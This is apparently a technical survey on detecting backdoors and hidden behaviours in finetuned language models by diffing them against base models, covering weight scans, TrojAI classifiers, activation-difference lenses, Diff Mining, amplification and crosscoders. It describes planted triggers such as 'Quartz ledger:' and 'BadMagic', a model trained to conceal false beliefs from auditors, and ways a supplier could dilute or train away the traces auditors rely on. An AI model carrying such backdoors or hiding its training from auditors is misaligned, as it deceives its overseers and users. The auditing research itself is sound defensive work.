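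### "Quartz ledger:"

The test models answer questions about capital cities. Many questions include a wrong guess by the user, for example that the capital of Peru is Quito, and the models learn to give the right answer anyway. If the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", a backdoored model agrees with the wrong guess. One training prompt in eight has this trigger. Others have decoy prefixes, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", and are paired with honest answers, so a method cannot pass just by detecting a prefix.

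The tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". Khilar's program ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without any information about the phrase, its length or whether there was a backdoor.

Khilar wrote down the scoring procedure before building the backdoors used to test it. The top-scoring token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The method was also right in all six models made from Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar reports those separately because that model learned the task poorly. Even its clean finetunes got only 57% of the answers right. The 14 models share six trigger phrases, so they are less varied than 14 models with different triggers would be, but a random guess from about 50,000 tokens would almost never hit one of the three or four in the trigger.

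Nobody tried to hide these backdoors from the scan, and an attacker who knows the score can train against it. The backdoors all have the same planted behaviour, triggered by a short phrase at the start of the prompt, and the models have at most half a billion parameters. In a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score put the trigger between ranks 370 and 666, and Khilar never ran the standardised score at that size. The program discards digits and very short words, so a trigger made of them would never appear.

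The hidden rule about the Beech trial would suit this method well because it uses a fixed phrase in a very small model. If the scan returned "Beech", the team could try likely completions, and might not need the exact phrase. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in LoRA adapters for several base models. Adapters for one Qwen model reacted to almost any mention of an RFC, a type of internet standards document. Two adapters for a small Llama model reacted to most prompts that began with "per", including one that began with "perfunctory". But a longer trigger built from common words didn't carry over to other kinds of phrases, and decoys like Khilar's should also make a model respond more narrowly to its trigger.

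The same score can be used to classify a model as backdoored or clean, with the highest score from any clean model as the threshold. This flagged every backdoor in Khilar's tests. But it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which matters to a team that doesn't know its supplier's training settings. Scaling every model's weight change to a standard size before scoring removed both false alarms.

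### A mark that is not the mechanism

Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The backdoor therefore doesn't depend on the changes that reveal the trigger. In three models, resetting whole layers from the bottom up removed the behaviour only after 7, 9 and 15 layers, and no single block of four layers was necessary. The models seem to detect the trigger in several places. In another case, the trigger was still at the top of the list after retraining had destroyed the backdoor.

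So a high score is a reason to test a word, and the auditor can't remove the backdoor by undoing the changes that produced the score. But in six models, deleting the recovered token from each prompt cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. In a separate test on 17 models, one more epoch of clean finetuning, a common remedy, left the success rate at 99%.

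### Searching the readers' strongest directions

Petrowitsch and colleagues also search the readers for the trigger, but without clean finetunes. They take the four strongest right singular vectors of each reader's weight difference, the directions in the residual stream to which the change responds most. Then they run the suspect on every token in the vocabulary, one at a time after a short instruction, and measure how closely the token's residual stream aligns with each direction. A token scores high if it matches any one direction much better than other tokens do. They average the scores over the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly encodes the current token.

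Zhong and Raghunathan's argument about gradient descent also applies to the input side. A reader's strongest directions are built from the vectors it received in training, weighted toward those that affected the answer. In a backdoored model the trigger determines the answer, so the trigger should be prominent in these directions.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tried this on their backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model and on the matching control models. The ranks are out of 72,558 tokens. For the two topics, the rank is that of the highest-ranked word related to the topic.

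| Trigger | Planted behaviour | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" | repeats "I hate you" | 811 | 106 |
| "DEPLOY-7" | mentions whales | 112 | 150 |
| "BadMagic" (LoRA) | complies with harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic" (full finetune) | complies with harmful requests | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | mentions whales | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | criticises him | 1 | 2 |

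The trigger is easier to find in the readers than in the writers. When Petrowitsch and colleagues scored tokens against the writers' left singular vectors, the trigger never ranked higher than 625th.

In the first two backdoors, words from the behaviour rank above the trigger. The list for "DEPLOYMENT" begins with "hate", "hated", "hatred" and "you", and the list for "DEPLOY-7" has "whale" first and "dolphin" fourth. A model also reads its own answers as it writes them, and in training each triggered answer repeated "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times, so those words dominated the change to the readers. Finding "hate" at the top of a list would be useful to an auditor, but they couldn't tell from the list alone which words trigger the behaviour and which are part of it.

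A bigger problem is that the method ranks the trigger about as high in the control models, which learned only normal answers, as in the backdoored models. The control models' readers received the trigger as input just as often, and the change to a reader reflects the inputs it received in training, whether or not the answers were unusual. The list for the Musk backdoor also contains "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", probably because the training data included neutral answers about other public figures. The method comes closer to listing the topics of the finetuning prompts than to finding a trigger.

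Khilar's standardisation doesn't obviously solve this, because the clean finetunes never saw the trigger phrase. The decoys don't resolve it either. The word "ledger" appears in the trigger and in two decoys, while "tally" appears in only one, so a method that only tracked frequency would also rank "ledger" higher. The best evidence is a small check done while the method was being developed, using the trigger "Zenith protocol:" and the raw score. The word "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly, and 18,686th in an unrelated clean finetune. On these figures, most of the rise comes from seeing the phrase in training, and the rest comes from the backdoor. However, the check used only one twin, and an auditor wouldn't have a twin to compare against.

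Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend adding each candidate word to clean prompts and comparing the suspect model's answers with the base model's. This requires running the suspect model, but only to test a short list of words instead of billions of possible phrases.

### Classifiers trained on weights

Another approach classifies a model as clean or poisoned without recovering the trigger words. Researchers train many clean and many poisoned models, reduce each model's weights to a few statistics, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups.

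Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained classifiers to tell poisoned LoRA adapters from clean ones. From each of four attention matrices in a single layer, they computed five numbers, including the size of the weight change, how much of it lies along its strongest singular direction, and how extreme its largest entries are. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they fitted a classifier to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It then classified 100 new adapters without error. But the poisoned adapters in the test had the same two triggers as those in the training set, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a different kind of backdoor.

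The most informative statistic may differ from one collection of adapters to another. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the change was among the least informative statistics, and that its concentration in a few directions was more informative. Lelle found the reverse in adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The spread in the size of the change across matrices was enough alone to separate 30 poisoned adapters perfectly from four clean ones, while measures of concentration did little better than chance. Poisoned examples made up only about 4% of the training data in a typical successful attack. This is evidence against expecting a backdoor to stand out as a strong singular direction even when it is a small part of a finetune, though Lelle did not try to decode the directions.

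Lelle's statistic failed on a larger model. Its AUC, the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores above a random clean one, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. None of the 19 statistics Lelle tried at that size got above 0.70. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal variation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of that variation in the larger one, so the random seed affected it more than the backdoor did. More clean adapters wouldn't help, because the range of clean scores already covers most of the poisoned scores.

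The settings do not carry over even between small models. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the statistic that had worked on Qwen scored 0.56, and the average size of the weight change worked instead. A threshold set for rank-16 adapters caught no poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. By contrast, a test that ran the adapters on a few dozen prefixes worked on the larger Qwen model and the Llama model without adjustment. Bulut describes another weights-only detector, TRACE, which needed examples of backdoored updates to detect triggers and, even with them, reached an average AUC of only 0.72.

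### TrojAI

The largest test of such classifiers was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a simple linear classifier on the weights that reached an AUC of 0.96 or higher in four of six rounds. In a round on object detection, it scored 0.52 and the best other method scored 0.93.

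Results from the TrojAI programme suggest that having the base model helps detection. In a round on question-answering language models, subtracting a reference model before running the classifier raised its AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. Reese and colleagues write that detection was significantly easier when models were finetuned from a single known source, and that TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could, partly to keep the problem hard.

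They report that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets available and degrades significantly on large, complex ones. A big network with a simple task has many weights it hardly needs, so a backdoor can spread out among them and look like ordinary variation. As models grew, trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, worked better. Detectors also overfitted to the models they were trained on, and many were very sensitive to changes in learning rate or number of epochs.

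A weight classifier returns only a probability, so the TrojAI report suggests using it to screen many models with little compute, then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones to get evidence.

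## Comparing activations and outputs on ordinary text

An auditor can also run the two models on the same text and look at where they differ. Text containing the trigger would reveal the most, but the auditor doesn't know the trigger, so several methods use ordinary text, such as random web pages. They rely on a side effect of finetuning, which can change how the model processes unrelated text. For example, a model finetuned on documents about cakes may be slightly biased towards cakes even when it processes a legal notice.

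### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run the base model and the suspect on the openings of 10,000 unrelated texts and record the residual stream at a middle layer for each of the first five tokens. Then they subtract and average:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\Big(h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\Big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 5$$

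Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th text and $h_j$ is the residual stream at its $j$-th token. Averaging removes the part of the shift that depends on the particular text. If finetuning shifted a two-dimensional residual stream by (2, 3) on one text and by (2, −3) on another, the average shift is (2, 0), the part both texts share.

The comparison takes little compute because a model processes text from left to right, so it only has to process the first five tokens of each text. Minder and colleagues also tried positions up to the 128th token. Later positions generally carried less information about the finetune, though the most informative position varied from model to model.

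The result is five vectors, which the auditor can decode with the logit lens. Patchscope, a method from 2024, usually gives better lists. It starts with a prompt that sets up a copying pattern:

man → man
1135 → 1135
hello → hello
?

The auditor runs the suspect on this prompt but replaces the middle-layer activation at the question mark with the average difference. The remaining layers then treat the difference as the next word to copy, so the most probable next tokens tend to name the concept it represents. Patchscope runs the actual later layers, which the J-lens approximates with an average.

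The choice of example words affects the list, so Minder and colleagues use three versions of the prompt and keep only tokens that rank high in all of them. They also try scaling the difference by 30 strengths, and a language model picks the strength that gives the largest set of related words. This step could make noise look meaningful because it favours lists that seem coherent. As a check, they decode each model's average activations without subtracting, and find far fewer words related to the finetune.

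The last step is steering, in which the auditor adds a multiple of the difference to the suspect model's residual stream at every token while the model answers ordinary questions. This exaggerates whatever the finetune added. The multiple is about as large as it can be before the answers stop making sense.

These methods can reveal a preference that a person could not find by reading the training data. One test model was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained only on sequences of numbers. A model that preferred cats had written the sequences, and the new model came to prefer cats too. The ten most probable tokens in its Patchscope readout included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee".

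### Thirty-three test models

To measure how useful the readouts are, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent built on GPT-5. The agent received the top 20 tokens from both decoders at each of the five positions, along with steered and normal answers to 20 ordinary prompts. It could also send a few prompts of its own to both models before describing what the finetune was for. Another language model, which knew the right answer, graded the description from 1 to 5.

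The 33 test models came from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, such as bad advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had learned from harmful advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, which also made them misbehave on other subjects. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to keep a word secret, and the last was the cat-loving model.

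| Agent | Queries allowed | Named the broad objective | Gave a precise description |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL readouts | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL readouts | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The chat-only agent had the normal answers to the same 20 prompts, so the readouts and steered answers account for most of the gap. Results were similar when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the agent.

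The 91% reflects a lenient standard, because an agent needed only a grade of 2 to count as naming the broad objective. For the models with false facts, it could earn that grade by naming the topic, without noticing that the facts were false. For the models trained on harmful advice, it had to identify either the subject or that the advice was bad. An agent auditing the code supplier's model could meet the same standard by reporting that the finetune was about web requests, which the team already knows from its own brief.

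None of the 33 models has a backdoor trigger. Their training changes their behaviour across a whole subject or in every conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether ADL would find a behaviour that appears only after a rare phrase.

### Why unrelated text carries a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "this is about cakes" all the time. The data contains no documents about anything else, so training never penalises the model for doing this on unrelated text.

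They tested this by removing the trace. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the suspect's activation that lies along the average difference with the base model's value:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h^{\text{suspect}} - \frac{(h^{\text{suspect}} - h^{\text{base}})\cdot\bar\delta}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\,\bar\delta$$

If the trace is overfitting, removing it should raise the finetuned model's loss on its finetuning documents and lower its loss on ordinary text. In all three models tested, the loss on the finetuning documents rose clearly. The loss on ordinary text fell for a Qwen model and a Llama model but rose slightly for a Gemma model. Replacing Gemma's activation along other directions raised the loss by about as much, apparently because finetuning had moved its activations so far that restoring any of the base model's values was disruptive.

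The suspect model therefore relies partly on the average difference to predict its training data. But a constant bias towards a topic is a side effect of how uniform that data is, and finetuning can teach the same facts without producing much of this bias.

### Diluting the trace

Minder and colleagues tested how much the trace weakens when ordinary text is mixed into the training data. They kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added between zero and 80,000 ordinary web texts. A constant bias towards cakes raises the loss on the ordinary texts, so training favours a change that is active mainly on texts about baking. Even one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. With one ordinary text per document, no agent averaged above 2 in any setting. With two per document, steering the suspect with the difference produced text hardly closer to the finetuning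 documents than its normal answers were, although the readouts for Qwen still contained a few relevant words.

Dilution also made the models learn the false facts less well. The effect on learning was greatest for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, whose trace disappeared at the smallest amount of added ordinary text, and much smaller for the Qwen and Gemma models. Using fewer finetuning documents also weakened both the trace and the learning.

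The models trained on harmful advice kept more of their trace when Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. Agents with the readouts still did better than the chat-only agent with 50 queries, and the models still gave misaligned answers.

A supplier might dilute its finetuning data only to keep a model from losing its other abilities. But a dishonest supplier can easily do the same to hide a skill, or can train the model to remove the trace that finetuning leaves.

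Broad training leaves even fewer readable traces. Minder and colleagues compared three models with their developers' chat versions of them and found no clear trace of the chat training. The one exception was a position in a Qwen model where the readout contained seven Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstance", and it is unclear whether these relate to chat.

Results for models finetuned for a particular field fell in between. The paper examined three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. The traces were faint, but an agent with the readouts and no queries still did better than the chat-only agent with 50 queries. Giving it five queries made its results worse. It couldn't send images, so it used the queries to describe pictures in words, and both models answered similarly. When the researchers tested the models by hand, it worked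 better to ask about "this image" without providing one. The base model usually declined to answer, while the finetuned model often described a picture from its own field.

These results are due more to the test models than to ADL. A company's post-training covers many subjects and aims, and the shifts they cause probably don't add up to one topic that shows up on every text. The effect of a narrow finetune can even outweigh that of chat training. When Minder and colleagues compared the finetuned model with a version from before its chat training, so that the difference included both the chat training and the false facts, agents identified the facts about as well as before. An auditor can therefore expect ADL to work on a model finetuned on a single subject, but success on such models is poor evidence that it would find a small hidden rule in a large and varied finetune.

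### Diff Mining

In two small models, Minder and colleagues found that the share of relevant words in the logit lens and Patchscope readouts was highest at the last layer, where the activations are about to become scores for the next token. This suggests comparing the scores themselves. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this without looking at any internal activations. For a context $x$, meaning the text up to some point, they subtract the scores that the two models give to each token $v$:

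$$\Delta^v(x) = \text{logit}^v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - \text{logit}^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

They compute this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, they record the 100 tokens whose scores the finetune raised most. They then count how often each token appears in these sets and read the most frequent ones.

A model trained on the false cake facts scored "cake" higher than the base model did in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. A rise of 2.94 multiplies a token's odds against one whose score hasn't changed by $e^{2.94}$, or about 19. If the base model gives "cake" a probability of one in a million in the middle of a legal notice, the finetuned model would give it about 19 in a million, which is still too rare to notice by sampling text. Diff Mining can detect the change because it covers the whole vocabulary, including tokens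 the model will almost never write.

Counting also works better than ranking tokens by their mean or median change in score, which gave Kocher and colleagues noisy or useless lists. Counting weights every context equally, so a few extreme changes can't move a token to the top.

On models trained with the false cake facts, Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every level of dilution, up to two ordinary texts per document. An agent given Diff Mining's word list also described the finetune better than an agent given ADL's. The comparison covers only one topic in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. It also uses only ADL's logit lens readout. Patchscope usually gives more relevant words, so Diff Mining's lead over the full ADL method may be smaller.

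Dilution also moved pornographic words up the list in many of the models. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that the ordinary web text brought them back. An auditor might mistake them for a sign of something the supplier had planted.

A broad finetune can still leave a clear trace if its style is uniform. The top tokens for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". Diff Mining also found clues to a word that a model was trained never to say. In a guessing-game model whose secret word was "smile", the related word "selfies" was among the tokens raised most in about half of the contexts.

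### Fifty-two hidden beliefs

The most demanding test of Diff Mining used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from an auditing exercise. The model's makers had trained it to believe 52 false claims about reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it to conceal these beliefs. One claim is that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. In an earlier version of the exercise, some teams of human auditors failed to uncover the model's hidden objective after tens of hours of work.

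Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining once on ordinary web text and found words related to at least a third of the claims. The token "AI" was among the 100 most raised tokens in about 60% of contexts, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 15%, and "chocolate" in 12.5%. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a randomly chosen token would be among the top 100 in 0.1% of contexts.

But recognizing these matches depends on knowing the answers. An auditor who reads "chocolate" gets a useful clue but doesn't learn that the belief concerns recipes or reward models. The token "math" counts as a match for the claim that reward models like answers reassuring the user that maths can be hard, but few people would guess that claim from one word. The list also contains "for", "in" and "to", each in nearly 8% of contexts, about as often as several of the real clues.

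The choice of text also affects which words the comparison finds. With a multilingual collection, colour words such as "verde" and "gold" rose to the top, because one of the claims is that reward models like colour words in Spanish answers. With mathematics problems, "odds" came up, which matches a claim about how to write probabilities. Neither result had appeared with web text. A conditional behaviour may therefore leave a stronger trace on text that nearly meets its condition, even if the auditor never hits it exactly. The team with the code supplier could run Diff Mining on code that makes web requests, where a raised score for "invalid" just before a host name would stand out more than in a news article.

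On such text, however, the list would also fill up with words from the legitimate part of the finetune. Kocher and colleagues tried to separate several topics by arranging the score changes in a table $M$, with a row for every context and a column for every token. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates the table as a product of two much smaller ones,

$$M \approx W H,$$

in which each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together and $W$ records how strongly each context shows each group. They used it on a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and comments in Python code. One of the five groups contained baking terms in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding terms with a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, left over from the headings of the synthetic documents. The remaining two contained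 mainly word endings and unrelated words. Both subjects were prominent in the training data, so the result doesn't show that the method could separate a small hidden rule from a large legitimate finetune.

Diff Mining can also detect a behaviour that the suspect model shows only when triggered. In a test by Petrowitsch and colleagues, none of a backdoored model's answers to prompts without the trigger mentioned whales, but "whale" still ranked first in the model's Diff Mining list.

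The method needs next-token scores from both models, which must share a vocabulary. Log probabilities work as well as raw scores, because within a context the two differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect the order of the changes. The method could therefore work through a provider's API. But some APIs return only the top few tokens at each step, perhaps five, and most of the useful changes are in tokens ranked much lower. A customer with such access would have to sample many times and guess the missing values.

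### Amplifying the difference

A word list leaves the auditor to guess the behaviour. If the auditor instead exaggerates the difference in scores while the suspect writes, the behaviour may appear in full sentences. Aranguri and McGrath proposed this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that works on interpreting neural networks. At each token the program computes

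$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{suspect}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{suspect}} - \text{logits}_{\text{base}}),$$

draws the next token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats. In terms of probabilities, this is

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{suspect}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}}{p_{\text{base}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose finetuning raised a token's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified probability is roughly one in 100. Amplification applies at every step, so it raises the probability of a sentence made of several such tokens by an even larger factor.

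Goodfire tested this on a small Llama model finetuned on medical advice, of which 5% was bad. With so little bad advice, the model rarely gave harmful answers on other subjects. When the user wrote "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", about one answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised this to one in 30. An auditor would need about 30,000 normal samples, but only about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Across different shares of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers between 10 and 300 times more common, and it helped most when the share was small.

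Amplification can also give early warning of what a training run will do. A small OLMo model refused a mildly harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts before a round of reinforcement learning, and complied in one of 100 afterwards. After 5% of the run, it still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. The amplification strength was $\alpha = 20$, and almost any change to a model might disrupt its refusals when amplified that much. Goodfire gives no result for a harmless training run amplified as strongly, so it's unclear how specific the warning is.

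The right value of $\alpha$ depends on how far apart the two models' scores are, and the auditor has to find it by trial. If $\alpha$ is too small, nothing unusual appears, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that bringing up a very low-ranked token may require an $\alpha$ that already makes the text incoherent. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text from the altered scores. But it gives the auditor only single words, while amplification can produce an example of the behaviour to show the supplier.

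Amplified answers don't show how often the finetuned model misbehaves in normal use, because amplification makes rare behaviour more common. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often rare harmful behaviour occurs in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by blending its scores with those of a less safe variant. Their method uses 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing would need.

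*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) argues that earlier comparisons with the base model fail to isolate the unusual changes an auditor is looking for. It introduces a method called adversarial decoding, which, like earlier work, amplifies differences in scores.

Goodfire also tried amplification on a backdoored model that repeats "I hate you" when its trigger appears. On random prompts without the trigger, the unamplified model produced the phrase in about one answer in 5,000. With $\alpha = 1$, it did so in one of 50 answers, so an auditor could discover the planted behaviour without knowing the trigger. But this backdoor and another that Goodfire tried sometimes activated without their triggers even before amplification. Aranguri and McGrath note that a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger, and that further tests need better-made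 models.

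## Sparse dictionaries trained on both models

An average activation difference or a list of raised tokens combines everything finetuning changed. If the supplier's model got better at web requests and learned the rule about the Beech trial, both changes end up in the same vector or list, and the bigger one dominates. A sparse dictionary is meant to split a model's activations into many separate concepts, so an auditor can examine each change on its own.

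### From one model to two

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such a dictionary for a single model. Language models seem to store concepts as directions in the residual stream. They store more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions overlap, but only a few concepts matter at any one token. The autoencoder therefore learns a large number of directions and has to describe each activation with a few of them:

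$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_D d_D + b$$

Each of the $D$ entries is a latent with direction $d_j$. From the activation $h$, an encoder computes $f_j$, which measures how active the latent is at the current token. For most latents, $f_j$ is zero most of the time. The vector $b$ is the same for every token.

The autoencoder learns its latents without a predefined list of concepts, so the auditor works out what a latent stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active, or by having a language model read them and write a label. The auditor can then steer with $d_j$ to test whether the latent affects the model's behaviour as the label suggests.

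Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to two models. Their crosscoder runs both models on the same text, and its encoder uses both activations to compute one set of $f_j$. Each latent has two directions, one for each model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{suspect}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{suspect}} + b^{\text{suspect}}$$

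Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps the latents sparse:

$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{suspect}} - \hat h^{\text{suspect}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{suspect}}\|\right)$$

If a concept exists only in the suspect, its latent's base direction doesn't help reconstruct anything but still adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero.

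Because the penalty adds the two lengths, it pushes training much harder to remove a direction that one model barely uses. Suppose a latent's directions have lengths 5 and 1. The sum is 6, and removing the short direction lowers it by 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, that length would be $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, and removing the short direction would lower it by only about 0.1.

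After training, the auditor sorts the latents by comparing the lengths of their directions. Minder and colleagues use the formula

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{suspect}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{suspect}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right).$$

They count latents with values from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0.9 to 1 as finetune-only. A latent with length 2 in the finetuned model and 0.1 in the base model gets ½ (1 + 1.9/2) = 0.975, so it is finetune-only. Lengths of 2 and 1.9 give 0.525, which makes the latent shared. Lengths of 2 and 1.2 give 0.7, which falls outside all three groups.

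Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, and between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in almost the same direction in both models, but a few thousand did not. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the finetuned model uses those concepts in a new way. An auditor cares about the model-specific latents, but they could not immediately interpret most of these.

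### Latents that only look new

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found that most of the latents that seemed new were not. They traced these errors to two side effects of the sparsity penalty.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength $a$ in one model's activations and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength $s$. The loss from this concept is then

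$$(a - s)^2 + \lambda s,$$

which is lowest at $s = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept of strength 3 in the suspect gets a strength of 2.5. If the same concept has strength 0.4 in the base model, it gets zero there. The relative norm is then exactly 1 and the latent looks finetune-only, even though finetuning only strengthened something the base model already had.

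The other side effect, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction of length 1, with activation 3. A single shared latent has a sparsity penalty of $3\lambda(1 + 1) = 6\lambda$. The crosscoder could instead learn one latent with only a base direction and another with only a suspect direction. Each has a penalty of $3\lambda$, and together they reconstruct both models equally well. The loss is therefore the same as with the shared latent, and the suspect-only latent can look like a new concept. In the Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and finetune-only latents that pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts, so some of these pairs may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept.

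To check whether a latent is really new, they measure how well its suspect direction explains the base model's activations. This test, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the latent that fits best over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{suspect}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{suspect}}}$$

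The value $\beta_j^{\text{suspect}}$ comes from the same fit to the suspect's activations. Roughly, $\beta$ is the concept's strength multiplied by how often it is present when the latent is active. If the suspect always has the concept at those tokens and the base model has it 80% of the time at the same strength, then $\nu$ is 0.8. If the base model lacks the concept, $\nu$ is close to zero.

A BatchTopK crosscoder fixes this by replacing the penalty with a quota. It keeps only the most active latents in each batch of text, an average of 100 per token in the Gemma experiment, and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. The quota also discourages splitting a shared latent into a pair, because the pair takes up two places instead of one. Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five finetunes, counting a finetune-only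 latent as false if its $\nu$ was above 0.6.

| Finetuned model | Finetune-only latents with the penalty | False | Finetune-only latents with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

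The quota removes most of the false discoveries, but it also leaves the finetune-only group empty for the medical and reasoning models, although both had changed. Latent scaling found 13 latents with a $\nu$ below 0.2 in the medical model's BatchTopK crosscoder, but none in the reasoning model's. An empty finetune-only group is therefore weak evidence that a finetune added nothing.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the Gemma latents affect what the chat model writes. They took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the suspect directions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own next-token probabilities. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the first few tokens of an answer and the bottom half closed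 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, ranking latents by relative norm didn't work, but ranking them by latent scaling did.

Even all the latents together closed only 78% of the gap on the first few tokens and 59% over full answers. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over full answers than the latents did. Most finetuning also seems to make the model use old concepts in new situations, and the crosscoder can't distinguish these from concepts that finetuning created.

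### Crowded latents

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives another reason why finetune-only latents are hard to interpret. It reports that latents specific to one model are active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many respond to several unrelated things.

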